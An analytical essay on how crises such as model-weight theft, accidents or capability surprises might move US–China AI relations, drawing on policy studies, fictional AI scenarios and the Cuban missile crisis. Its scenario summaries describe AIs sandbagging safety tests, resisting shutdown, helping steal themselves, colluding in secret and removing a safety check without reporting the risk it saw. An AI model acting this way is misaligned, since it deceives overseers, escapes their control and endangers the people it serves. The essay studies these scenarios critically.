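# Crises as turning points in US–China relations over AI

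## What does it mean for a crisis to move two AI powers between race, détente and conflict?

Companies in the United States and China make the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Both governments see progress in AI as critical to their economic and military competitiveness, as AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported, and they disagree over access to advanced chips, who has copied whose technology and how to regulate the industry. A rivalry like this can change gradually through budgets, trade rules and diplomacy, or within days through a crisis. Many forecasts of advanced AI centre on a crisis that shocks two racing powers into an agreement or a war.

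Suppose American investigators tell the president that Chinese intelligence officers have copied the country's best AI model. The stolen file contains the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies it has the model. The American developer still has its own copy, but nobody can recall the stolen one. The president's advisers have perhaps a few days to decide what to recommend before the news leaks.

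One adviser might favour an agreement. Washington has lost the lead it hoped to protect, at least for this generation of models, and thieves who got in once can probably get in again. Racing is less useful if the rival can copy the results. Both countries also now have the same powerful system, including any faults its makers have not yet found, so each has a stake in how carefully the other runs it.

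Another adviser could accept all of those facts and recommend going faster. A copied file is a snapshot: China has today's model, and the United States can lock the doors and build the next one. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in September 2026, about a milder form of copying, saying that China could "never get ahead" that way. A fictional scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, follows the same course. After China steals a leading model, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to the companies' security teams, and the companies keep pushing their capabilities forward above all else. (In *AI 2027*, another scenario, China steals the weights because it is falling behind.)

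The case for attacking depends on what the model can do. If it can carry out AI research, every week that China runs it may bring a better successor, and the snapshot argument fails. Sabotaging the data centres that run the copy would then look more attractive this month than next. That would be a preventive attack, meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later when no attack by the rival is imminent. Yusuf Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that China's methods of taking American AI were "inherently escalatory" and that Washington had to address them preemptively. Acting early can mean better security as easily as sabotage, but both follow from the same reasoning that delay helps China.

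A single strategy can combine these positions. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI. It also recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development and rehearsing when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. It advises Washington to prepare to steal the technology in case China develops AGI first, which reverses the roles in the opening case.

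Much of the advisers' disagreement is about first-mover advantage, the lasting gain a state expects from reaching a decisive AI capability before its rival. How large that gain looks depends partly on the definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. *Infinite Potential*, a RAND study (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), notes that some people define AGI by human-level performance at every intellectual task, while others stress the ability to reach superhuman levels rapidly. Under the second definition, a lead of a few months might be decisive. CNAS is more doubtful, because a state that built AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power by having it do valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and this could sometimes fail. An adviser who accepts this argument has less reason to act quickly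 after a theft, while one who expects a decisive advantage may think waiting is the most dangerous choice.

The nearest real parallel so far involves copying a model's behaviour, not its weights. In distillation, a developer puts millions of questions to a rival's model and trains another model on the answers. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House had accused mostly China-based actors of doing this to American models. The article judged that the accusation could complicate President Donald Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. On 8 September, the FBI and two other US security agencies named DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Beijing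 called the accusations unfounded.

Neither accusation stopped the talks. Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Beijing in May, and 18 days after the September advisory the two governments announced plans for an incident channel, an agreed line for telling each other about dangerous AI events. Both summits were already scheduled, so the sequence is poor evidence that the accusations caused any cooperation. It also offers little evidence of how Washington would react to the loss of a complete model.

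### Telling the three states apart

In a race, each side speeds up its AI development mainly because it fears the other will get ahead. Outsiders have to infer that fear from how governments and companies justify what they do, such as when a ministry defends its budget by pointing to the rival's models, or a company shortens its safety tests to release before a foreign competitor. Bessent made an almost pure version of the race argument in November 2026, when he said that American labs needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Fast progress alone is weak evidence of a race, since companies also hurry to beat competitors at home. The best test would be whether one side slowed down once it could confirm that the other had, but no one has run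 that test.

The two countries may also not be pursuing the same goal. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but that it does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and might never do so. A race towards AGI could therefore be rather one-sided, with Washington responding to a Chinese programme that mostly has other aims.

Détente is a state in which rivals remain rivals but keep agreed limits or working channels that lower the danger. Its signs are limits that both sides observe, a hotline that officials answer, and meetings that go ahead even when tensions rise. An announcement is weaker evidence, because two governments can declare a channel and never staff it. After the September summit, Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing described the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis-management mechanisms as an effort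 to make stability more durable (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), but no emergency has yet tested that effort.

Two AI powers are in conflict when they use force or openly destructive cyberattacks against each other. The signs are casualties, wrecked equipment and governments publicly naming an attacker. Spying, tariffs, chip bans and model distillation do not count. Sabotage that passes for a hardware fault counts only once somebody exposes it, so relations could appear to change overnight, months after the hostile act.

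Real relations mix these states, especially race and détente, because two governments can agree to avoid the worst dangers and still compete hard over everything else. Both race and détente continued after a scandal in November 2026, when Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, resigned after reports of, among other things, a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. (Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month.) On 13 November, *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) predicted that the affair would almost certainly bring tighter controls on chips for China but would probably not stop the two governments' planned AI safety talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened the controls, including those on chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres.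 Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen as planned on 19 November.

A forecaster would do better to ask separately whether the controls tightened, whether the meeting took place and whether anyone used force that week. The single question of whether relations were in a race or in détente would be hard to score.

### What counts as a crisis, and what starts one

A crisis is a short period in which leaders see a threat to basic values, little time to respond and a raised chance of fighting. The definition follows the political scientists Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2007), in *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2004*, a dataset that researchers use to compare crises across the past century. For a single state, they require that its highest-level decision-makers perceive three conditions, all arising from some change inside or outside the country: a threat to basic values, a finite time in which to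 respond, and a high probability of involvement in military hostilities. An *international* crisis is the wider event between states. Disruptive dealings between two or more adversaries intensify, with a high probability of military hostilities, and challenge the structure of an international system, whether the global one or a regional part of it. (An adverse change in the military balance during a war can also qualify.)

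The definition depends on what leaders perceive, so an undetected theft starts no crisis, but a false report of one can if the president believes it. The definition also requires a danger of fighting. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and damaged hospitals in both countries, and neither government suspected the other, leaders would face a grave threat and a short deadline, but the episode would not count as a crisis. Researchers have since collected 86 "near crises", in which leaders perceived a threat and a finite time to respond but the danger of fighting did not reach the level of a full crisis. Even so, a base rate (how often an outcome has followed in comparable past cases) taken from crisis data reflects mostly confrontations between adversaries, and may be a poor guide to accidents.

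The trigger is the event that starts a crisis, as distinct from the deeper causes that determine where it leads. In the opening case, the trigger is the discovery of the theft. The deeper causes, which predate it, are a shortage of chips that makes copying attractive, poor security at the developer, a belief in first-mover advantage, and the lack of anyone in Beijing whom Washington trusts enough to call. With different causes, the same discovery could lead only to the expulsion of a few diplomats. The distinction has shaped research on crises from early on. The ICB Project's *Project Info* lists triggers, outcomes and consequences among the topics scholars had little systematic knowledge of when the project began in 1975.

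Experts on AI and security disagree about which of the deeper causes is most dangerous. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI, when neither side can be sure what the other has, or from the rapid race itself. The answer affects what would help, because better information about the rival's progress would ease the ambiguity but might speed up a race if the news were bad.

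A branch point is a moment in a scenario when events could go two or more ways. It need not coincide with the trigger, and one crisis can contain several. After the theft, the scenario branches when investigators decide whom to blame, again when the president chooses a response, and again when Beijing decides how to answer. A forecast that treats only the first event as uncertain leaves out most of what is hard to predict.

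### Four kinds of trigger

Leaders see both exposed spying and a military clash as wrongdoing by the rival, but spying leaves them more choice in how to respond. A government can keep a spying case quiet, or expel a few people and carry on with its plans. When warships collide and sailors die, the public wants an answer, and each navy will have its own account of who turned first. The theft of an AI model also shows Washington that its rival has just caught up.

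A capability surprise is the sudden discovery that a rival's AI is much stronger than had been believed. Nobody has broken a rule, so there is no one to punish and nothing to apologise for. Leaders learn only that the rival is ahead, or closer than they thought, and that their own position may get worse with time. Even that may be disputed. CNAS warns that the emergence of AGI might be neither discrete nor observable, in which case intelligence agencies could argue for months about whether any surprise had occurred.

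An AI accident is the only one of the four that would naturally be taken as a sign that the technology endangers both sides. It is a warning shot if it is harmful or alarming, falls short of irreversible catastrophe, and reveals a larger danger. Hopes that a crisis will end in cooperation often rest on this kind of event. But the two sides can draw that lesson only after attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an attack or accident.

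Smith and colleagues watched this problem arise in four crisis exercises in which current and former officials and analysts played the president's senior advisers. The players faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. If China had launched it, they said, it was an act of war, and the United States should move to preempt Chinese action elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with Beijing to lock down networks. The players regarded these responses as mutually exclusive, since Washington could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its close help at the same time. All the players were Americans responding to a fictional scenario, so the exercises give no evidence about how Beijing would reason. They do show that the same damage can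 lead to opposite responses depending on a technical finding about its cause, which may take longer than the crisis allows.

### Why forecasters care about sudden moves

The same RAND team designed its exercises on the premise that the US government is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through rules made in advance, because the possible effects are so large and their form so uncertain. Smith and colleagues think policy is more likely to "evolve through crises and specific incidents" that demand a response. If they are right, extending today's trends in US–China relations up to the arrival of AGI will give the wrong answer, because the changes that matter will come in jumps. Contingency plans and lines of contact agreed beforehand would also have an outsized effect on where relations end up after each jump.

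The assumption that crises bring change motivates the exercises, but they do not test it. The events of 2026 support it only in part. New chip controls followed within days of a scandal, but the incident channel came out of scheduled summits, without an AI disaster to force it. Ordinary diplomacy can evidently produce at least the outline of an agreement. It is harder to say whether diplomacy can produce limits that require either side to give something up, and the expectation of change through crisis seems strongest for those limits.

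In early December 2026, US–China relations showed signs of both race and détente. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts thought new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal could test a fragile détente. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. But Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy under licence. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), and the two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

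## How do published AI scenarios use crises as turning points?

Several groups have written scenarios about what could end this mixture of race and détente. One of the most detailed is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By mid-2026 in the story, China holds about 12% of the world's AI computing power and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months.

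The plot depends on AI systems taking over AI research. By August 2027 OpenBrain's algorithms improve 25 times as fast as they would without AI help, and by September about 50 times as fast. At those speeds, a two-month lead is worth roughly four to eight years of ordinary research. Nearly all the decision-makers in the story believe something like this, so readers who doubt it have reason to doubt most of what the characters do next.

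### A theft, then a leak

In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese intelligence officers expect to get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's model weights, because the company will notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders consider whether to take the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, which can triple the pace of OpenBrain's research. The active part of the operation lasts less than two hours. A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The theft shows unmistakable signs of a state operation.

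The president adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has already put 40% of its AI computing power in a guarded zone with no outside connections. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan. This is the closest the main story comes to a US–China crisis in the strict sense. The next chapter is about research breakthroughs, and there is no account of how the two governments stood down.

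The theft speeds up the race. DeepCent hurries to get its copy running, and by August it is only two months behind. It still progresses at half OpenBrain's pace because it has too few chips, which fits the argument that a stolen model is a snapshot. But a two-month gap frightens Washington more than a six-month one did. The White House asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres as a last resort. It does so because officials have realised that AI systems now dominate AI research, not in response to any single event. Diplomats outline an arms-control treaty, but officials would rather widen the American lead, and Chinese overtures fail.

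In September, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that Agent-4, their newest model, is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals they did not intend. When they add random noise to copies of the model, the copies get better at some safety tasks, as though the model had been deliberately doing them badly. In October, a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, joined by China, Russia, India and Israel.

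The leak carries no immediate danger of fighting, so it is a warning shot rather than a crisis in the strict sense. It gives Washington a choice that the theft did not. Everything American leaders learned about their rival from the theft favoured going faster. Now they learn from the memo that their own AI may be the threat, so they can see a risk in going faster. But the earlier theft makes the choice harder, because the main argument against shelving Agent-4 is that DeepCent is just two months behind, and it is that close partly because it stole Agent-2.

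### How each ending reaches a deal

At the branch point, a committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. Given the same evidence, it votes six to four to continue in one ending and six to four to slow down in the other.

In *AI 2027*, if the committee continues, China soon seeks a treaty to pause development. By November 2027 DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that AI itself may be dangerous. He offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for the treaty, and most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue that the president should not stop while he is winning, and he agrees.

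This refusal challenges the expectation that a warning shot will bring agreement. Both countries have evidence of the danger, one is willing to make concessions for a treaty, and voters would support it. The deal fails because the leading country expects to gain more by continuing. The two countries do sign a treaty in 2029, after AI systems on both sides have persuaded their militaries to undertake an enormous build-up. Its central term requires both countries to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. The new system secretly serves the AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone.

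In the other ending, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds models that humans can monitor, and it loses its lead as a result. By December 2027 the two countries' best models are about equally capable. But the president has used emergency powers to combine the American companies' computing power, so OpenBrain has five times as much as DeepCent. Beijing expects to fall behind for good, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it cannot get one.

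Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but the two governments agree to none of them. Neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the monitoring technology, although engineers in both countries think it would work. Washington tightens its chip controls, and a few months later the president decides to try to win outright. The treaty comes in July 2028, when the Chinese AI secretly approaches the American one and the two bargain over how to divide the resources of outer space. The public version of their deal offers both countries almost everything they want, and Consensus-1 again enforces it.

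In both endings of the scenario, human leaders fail to agree even under a threat of war, and AI systems make the deals instead. The scenario does offer a serious argument for why such a deal might hold. Each country would switch its chips to the new system in stages. If one side broke its word when 30% of its chips had changed over, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. This argument addresses enforcement, but it gives a forecaster very little evidence about whether a frightened president and general secretary would sign anything without help from superhuman AI.

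The two endings of AI 2027 should not be read as equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible, and say they were not aiming at any particular outcome. They then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful one, and looked for the likeliest path on which humans stay in control. That path could be the likeliest of its kind and still be improbable.

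### The same accident with two outcomes

A disaster leads directly to a treaty in one of the eight futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025). The futures combine two possibilities for who leads AGI development (a single actor or several in a close race) with four outcomes (a stronger United States, stronger adversaries, both sides weaker, or a halt to development). Each future has a short story and a list of the assumptions behind it. Pavel and colleagues chose the futures for their impact rather than their likelihood, and say that none is a prediction.

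In "The Corked Bottle", an AI system malfunctions on a large scale and damages critical infrastructure. The alarm leads to a treaty under which countries restrict AGI development and let international monitors into their data centres. This scenario falls under "halted" in the grid, although development only slows. The United States and China both sign but keep funding AGI work outside the rules, and each watches the other for unexplained scientific breakthroughs or jumps in economic growth. The result is a weak détente that lowers the danger somewhat.

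A similar accident in "The Wild Frontier" leads to no agreement. AI systems again malfunction and may damage critical infrastructure, but AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and small states already have it. Governments are too busy coping with the results to control the technology. According to Pavel and colleagues, the treaty in "The Corked Bottle" depends on the warning coming early enough to restrict access. It also depends on AGI staying expensive or difficult enough that only a few actors can build it. The outcome therefore depends more on the cost of the technology and the timing of the accident than on the accident itself.

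No single event triggers "Cold War 2". The United States and China reach rough parity, and neither feels it can let the other gain an advantage, so both build AGI as fast as possible while trying to deny the other chips and research. Autonomous weapons and the dispute over Taiwan raise the risk of war, but war does not break out. The important assumption is again about cost: more than one country can build AGI, but it is so expensive that the United States and China crowd out everyone else.

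The grid labels the last future, "Mushroom Cloud Computing", as war, although the story stops before anyone fires. China sees the American lead growing and its own access to chips shrinking, and comes to believe that its decline will be permanent. It might then try harder to take control of Taiwan, perhaps by threatening military action. Pavel and colleagues compare its position with Japan's before Pearl Harbor. The pressure builds for years and no particular event sets it off, so the story explains why a crisis might be dangerous but doesn't include one. It also doesn't explain how any fighting would halt AI development.

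Only "The Corked Bottle" depends on a single identifiable event. The other scenarios depend mostly on who can build AGI, how much it costs and whether it obeys its makers.

### When several companies compete

A later scenario by a researcher working with the AI Futures Project, the group that created the fictional companies OpenBrain and DeepCent, has the widest range of triggers. In this scenario, mentioned earlier, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to several AI companies after a theft. Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain, and the AI system Agent-4 fights back when humans try to shut it down.

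The theft of Agent-2 speeds up the race here too, but the companies now have a second reason to hurry, since any that slows down loses to its American competitors. The next crisis begins when a hospital network uses an AI model to update the software that dispenses its medicines. To make the system faster, the model removes a safety check that staff rarely needed, and four intensive-care patients die in what the scenario calls a "fatal warning shot". The model's logs show that it had identified the risk but did not report it. Protests break out in several states, and Congress requires AI companies to hand over their best models for security testing. The company responsible raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4% to 9%. Relations with China do not change, because the patients and the company are all American and nobody has a reason to contact Beijing.

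China then steals Agent-4 as well, with the model's help. No crisis follows, because nobody in Washington finds out. Meanwhile, the memo about Agent-4 leaks, and the president orders the model's shutdown. For the first time, the United States seriously considers a joint pause with China and starts funding the technology to verify one. But many Chinese experts doubt the American test results, and a story spreads in Beijing that Washington rejected Agent-4 because it would not serve American dominance. China's own AI, which is secretly working with Agent-4, encourages this story. Even so, DeepCent freezes its copies of Agent-4 as a precaution.

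In November, American intelligence discovers that China has a far stronger model than it had two months earlier. This capability surprise temporarily ends the interest in restraint. The president forces OpenBrain to give most of its computing power to a rival company whose model looks more trustworthy, and more than 300,000 automated researchers start working to overtake China.

Agent-4 has by now spread copies of itself to governments that resent American power. The final turning point comes on 4 December, when an Iranian drone swarm hits an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China warn that further AI progress could justify a nuclear response. The United States retaliates only against Iran's drones, and by the end of the month it signs a treaty with China and a handful of other countries to stop AI development.

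That looks like the clearest case in any of these stories of conflict leading to cooperation, but fear of war only partly explains the deal. American leaders have just regained the lead and are inclined to ignore the threats. Their own AI, which is loyal and honest, persuades them that the hostile AIs do not fear retaliation as humans do and that a deal is safer. The AIs then settle the terms among themselves. Without a trustworthy adviser, the president might respond to the same threats by pressing on.

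For the first few months, the treaty relies on crude measures. Governments shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) analyse a milder version of the second measure, in which a group of, for example, 128 chips keeps fast connections internally but has only slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but they could not efficiently join a large training run elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology, along with physical access to the data centres.

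Scher and Thiergart ask how Washington and Beijing could check each other's compliance with an agreement, and they assume the "substantial political will" to make one. Leaders in the crisis stories need a reason to develop that will. Scher and Thiergart write that once leaders had it, inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but most of the more sophisticated methods need years of research. A treaty signed in the weeks after a disaster would therefore depend on letting foreign inspectors into the most secret buildings in both countries. They also note that an agreement might be unnecessary, at least for a while, if strong chip controls and security preserved the American lead.

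### Which triggers lead where

| Event | Kind of trigger | First response | Effect on US–China relations | Assumption behind the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2 | Exposed spying | Failed sabotage, forces around Taiwan | Faster race | A lead of a few months is decisive |
| Leaked memo, race ending | Warning shot | US keeps using the model and later refuses a pause | Race and arms build-up, then a sham treaty | The side in front will not stop |
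| Leaked memo, slowdown ending | Warning shot | US shuts the model down and loses its lead | Race continues, then a treaty made by AIs | AIs can enforce what humans cannot |
| China considers war, slowdown ending | Fear of falling behind | Talks fail, tighter chip controls | Race continues | Neither government will be seen giving in |
| "The Corked Bottle" | Accident | Treaty with monitoring | Détente with cheating on both sides | The warning comes early and AGI is costly |
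| "The Wild Frontier" | Accidents | Governments struggle to cope | No agreement | AGI is cheap and widespread |
| "Cold War 2" | None | None | Race at rough parity | Neither can let the other gain an edge |
| "Mushroom Cloud Computing" | None; slow decline | Possible Chinese threats over Taiwan | Brink of conflict | China sees its decline as permanent |
| Hospital deaths | Accident | New American law, more safety work | No change | The harm is a domestic matter |
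| Discovery of China's stronger model | Capability surprise | US pools its computing power | Faster race | The lead can be won back |
| Iranian drone strike | Military attack | Limited retaliation | Treaty to stop development | A trustworthy AI advises a deal |

The scenarios are most consistent about spying and capability surprises, which speed up the race whenever they occur. Accidents and warning shots vary in their effects, leading to a treaty in one scenario, domestic regulation in another and disorder in a third. In December 2027, threats of force fail in one scenario and succeed in another, where the United States has an AI adviser it trusts.

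The scenarios' agreement about spying is weaker evidence than it looks. The multi-company scenario deliberately copies the earlier one's timeline and theft, and also borrows the idea of Consensus-1 from it. The same team wrote both, so together they count for little more than one scenario. RAND's set is more independent, though Pavel and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as an earlier detailed scenario.

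### Argument or plot?

The link from decline to war is the best defended. Pavel and colleagues support it with Pearl Harbor, the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Stuxnet, a cyberattack on Iran's nuclear facilities. They also give reasons why China might hold back, including its nuclear weapons and its dependence on world trade. But in all their examples, a state acted. A forecaster would also need cases in which a state feared a rival's new technology and left it alone, which are harder to find because less happened.

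The link from accident to treaty has much less support. Pavel and colleagues list as an assumption that an AI incident *can* set off international action. Their historical comparisons, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of the 1980s, show what such an agreement might look like but do not show an accident producing one. In an earlier version of "The Corked Bottle", which the team described to the 26 experts it interviewed, countries halted AGI because they judged the risks too great, with no mention of an incident. The team seems to have chosen the outcome first and added the accident later as a way to reach it. If anything, the interviews are evidence against the link, because experts doubted that international governance was feasible and thought cooperation between powers that distrust each other was unlikely to succeed.

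*AI 2027* describes the theft in technical detail, down to about 25 servers each leaking some 4% of the model, but covers the effect on relations in only a few sentences. These list the retaliation and the military moves, with little explanation of why leaders chose them over other responses. Roughly 25 tabletop exercises informed the story, so the reactions are probably based partly on how real players behaved. But a single narrative cannot show how many players chose restraint, which anyone estimating the branch's probability would want to know.

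In the multi-company scenario, a treaty follows the drone strike and holds. Its author found it also plausible that the deal would collapse and lead to world war, but chose the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. The author also tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that served many nations. Both ran into problems, and the author was unsure whether this revealed something about the world or only a lack of imagination. This uncertainty and the modeling choice are good reasons not to count the story as evidence that military clashes produce agreements.

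### Crises the stories leave out

Real governments often back away from a confrontation without settling anything. In AI 2027, the stand-off over Taiwan after the theft of Agent-2 must end this way, since neither war nor a settlement follows, but AI 2027 doesn't describe how it ends. Crises that fade are dull to read about, but they could be the most common kind, and a forecaster who learned only from scenarios would expect too many turning points.

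The characters in these scenarios also learn little from earlier crises. In AI 2027, the theft of Agent-2 affects the later choice over Agent-4 because it shortens the American lead, not because leaders learned in February how their opponents behave under pressure. No one faces a second detected theft, or a second accident at the same hospital network, and responds differently because of the first. Repeated crises could make officials calmer and more practised, or they could use up their patience.

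Investigators in these scenarios also spend little time on the wrong suspect. The White House knows at once that a state has stolen Agent-2, and the hospital's AI has left logs of what it did. In the RAND exercises that Smith and colleagues ran, by contrast, uncertainty about the source of a cyberattack left players with incompatible plans. None of the scenarios' main turning points is an accident that first looks like sabotage, though such accidents may be among the most dangerous events.

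The largest gap in these scenarios is their treatment of Beijing. Pavel and colleagues wrote their futures to help American policymakers prepare, and half of the outcomes in their grid concern whether the United States or its adversaries come out stronger. Kokotajlo and his co-authors give China's leaders debates and fears of their own, but those leaders mostly react to their distance from OpenBrain, and when they fall behind, they steal, threaten or ask for a treaty. There is no Chinese whistleblower, no angry Chinese public and no accident in a Chinese data centre that officials must decide whether to report. In the multi-company version, a hostile AI steers much of what Beijing believes. If CNAS is right that AGI does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, Chinese leaders might respond to a leaked American memo or a growing American lead with far less urgency than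 any of these authors expect.

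## Did the Cuban missile crisis cause the arms control that followed it?

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best-known case of two nuclear-armed rivals coming close to war and then signing agreements with each other. Within ten months, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to set up a hotline and to stop all nuclear tests except those underground. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson compares the AI rivalry with that period. He thinks a similar confrontation over Taiwan's chip factories is closer than most experts assume, and he wants Washington and Beijing to move to arms control before it comes. The Cuban case gives forecasters a reason to expect agreements *after* such a confrontation only if the crisis caused the ones that followed it.

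### Thirteen days and some slow letters

On 14 October 1962, an American U-2 spy plane photographed missile sites under construction in Cuba. The sites had launching positions for 24 medium-range and 12 intermediate-range Soviet missiles, according to *The Missiles of October*, an essay written twenty years later for Commentary. From 16 to 22 October, President John F. Kennedy and his advisers secretly debated a surprise air strike, an invasion, a blockade and diplomacy. They chose a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine, and Kennedy announced it on television on 22 October. Over the following days, the United States assembled an invasion force of 100,000 men in Florida.

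Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, exchanged ten letters during the crisis, and they sometimes misunderstood each other. On 24 October, Khrushchev sent a letter condemning the blockade as aggression, and Kennedy concluded that the Soviet ships were "coming through". But according to Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), Khrushchev had ordered the ships to turn back before he sent the letter, and they did so more than 500 nautical miles from the blockade line.

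Two days later, at 4:43 p.m. Moscow time, a messenger brought the American embassy a long letter from Khrushchev (1962), published as *Khrushchev to Kennedy*. The embassy translated it and cabled it to the White House, which received it at 9:15 p.m. Washington time, more than eleven hours after it was delivered. Khrushchev compared the crisis to a knot in a rope that would tighten as both men pulled. He offered to send no more weapons if Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba, and suggested that the Soviet military specialists there would then have no reason to stay. The Americans took this as an offer to remove the missiles, though he did not say so outright.

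On 27 October, a second Soviet letter demanded that the United States also withdraw its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, and an American U-2 was shot down over Cuba. Kennedy publicly accepted the first offer. His brother Robert, the attorney general, privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the Jupiters would go soon. They were obsolete, and Kennedy had wanted them out anyway. Khrushchev announced his agreement by radio the next morning. Kennedy wrote in his reply that he was answering the broadcast because the official text had not reached him yet (Kennedy, 1962, *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*).

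The danger of war had been real. Kennedy put the chance at "between 1 in 3 and even", according to *Cuban Missile Crisis 50*, a retrospective essay. He did not know that the Soviet Union had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons on the island, or that its local commander could have launched them without further codes from Moscow.

### From the crisis to two agreements

Kennedy and Khrushchev turned to arms control on the day the crisis ended. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on their letters of 28 October records that Khrushchev wanted to continue discussing nuclear weapons and disarmament, and Kennedy replied that a test ban should be among the priorities. On 12 December, at a disarmament conference in Geneva, the United States proposed a direct communications link. A week later, Khrushchev wrote that the end of the Cuban crisis made it possible to solve the "far simpler question"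 of nuclear tests.

The test ban then stalled over inspections. The United States wanted the right to inspect the sites of tremors that might be earthquakes or underground explosions. Kennedy wrote in his reply, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), that American negotiators had already come down from between 12 and 20 inspections a year to between eight and ten. Khrushchev offered two or three, believing that an American negotiator had mentioned a number between two and four. The negotiator denied this. In January, Khrushchev added that he still thought inspections unnecessary and was offering them only for the sake of a deal.

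In June, Kennedy tried to restart the talks with a speech at American University. He announced in *American University Commencement Address* (1963) that he, Khrushchev and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, had agreed to hold high-level talks in Moscow on a comprehensive test ban. He also promised that the United States would not be the first to resume testing in the atmosphere. The speech never mentions Cuba, but its warning that nuclear powers must avoid forcing each other to choose between "a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war" recalls the crisis. Khrushchev later called it the greatest speech by an American president since Roosevelt, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *John F. Kennedy's Strategy of Peace Speech*.

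Ten days after the speech, on 20 June, the two governments signed the hotline agreement. It provided for a teleprinter link, although people often imagine the hotline as a red telephone. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), messages would travel by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as backup. Each side would write in its own language and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. On 25 July, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in outer space.

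### The best case for the crisis as cause

Fear is the most obvious link between the crisis and the agreements. Both leaders had discussed nuclear war for years, but during the crisis they spent a week wondering whether they were about to start one. Khrushchev, who had fought in two wars, warned on 26 October that if another began, neither leader would have the power to stop it. Two days later, Kennedy wrote that events had been close to becoming "unmanageable".

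The crisis also gave each leader some evidence that the other wanted to avoid war. In his letter of 27 October, Khrushchev (1962) told Kennedy that his willingness to keep their ships apart had strengthened Khrushchev's belief that he cared about preserving peace. Khrushchev also increased his demands that day, so this was partly flattery. The concessions both leaders made to end the confrontation are better evidence than the letter. Such evidence mattered for arms control because a leader who thinks his rival would welcome a war has little reason to sign a treaty with him.

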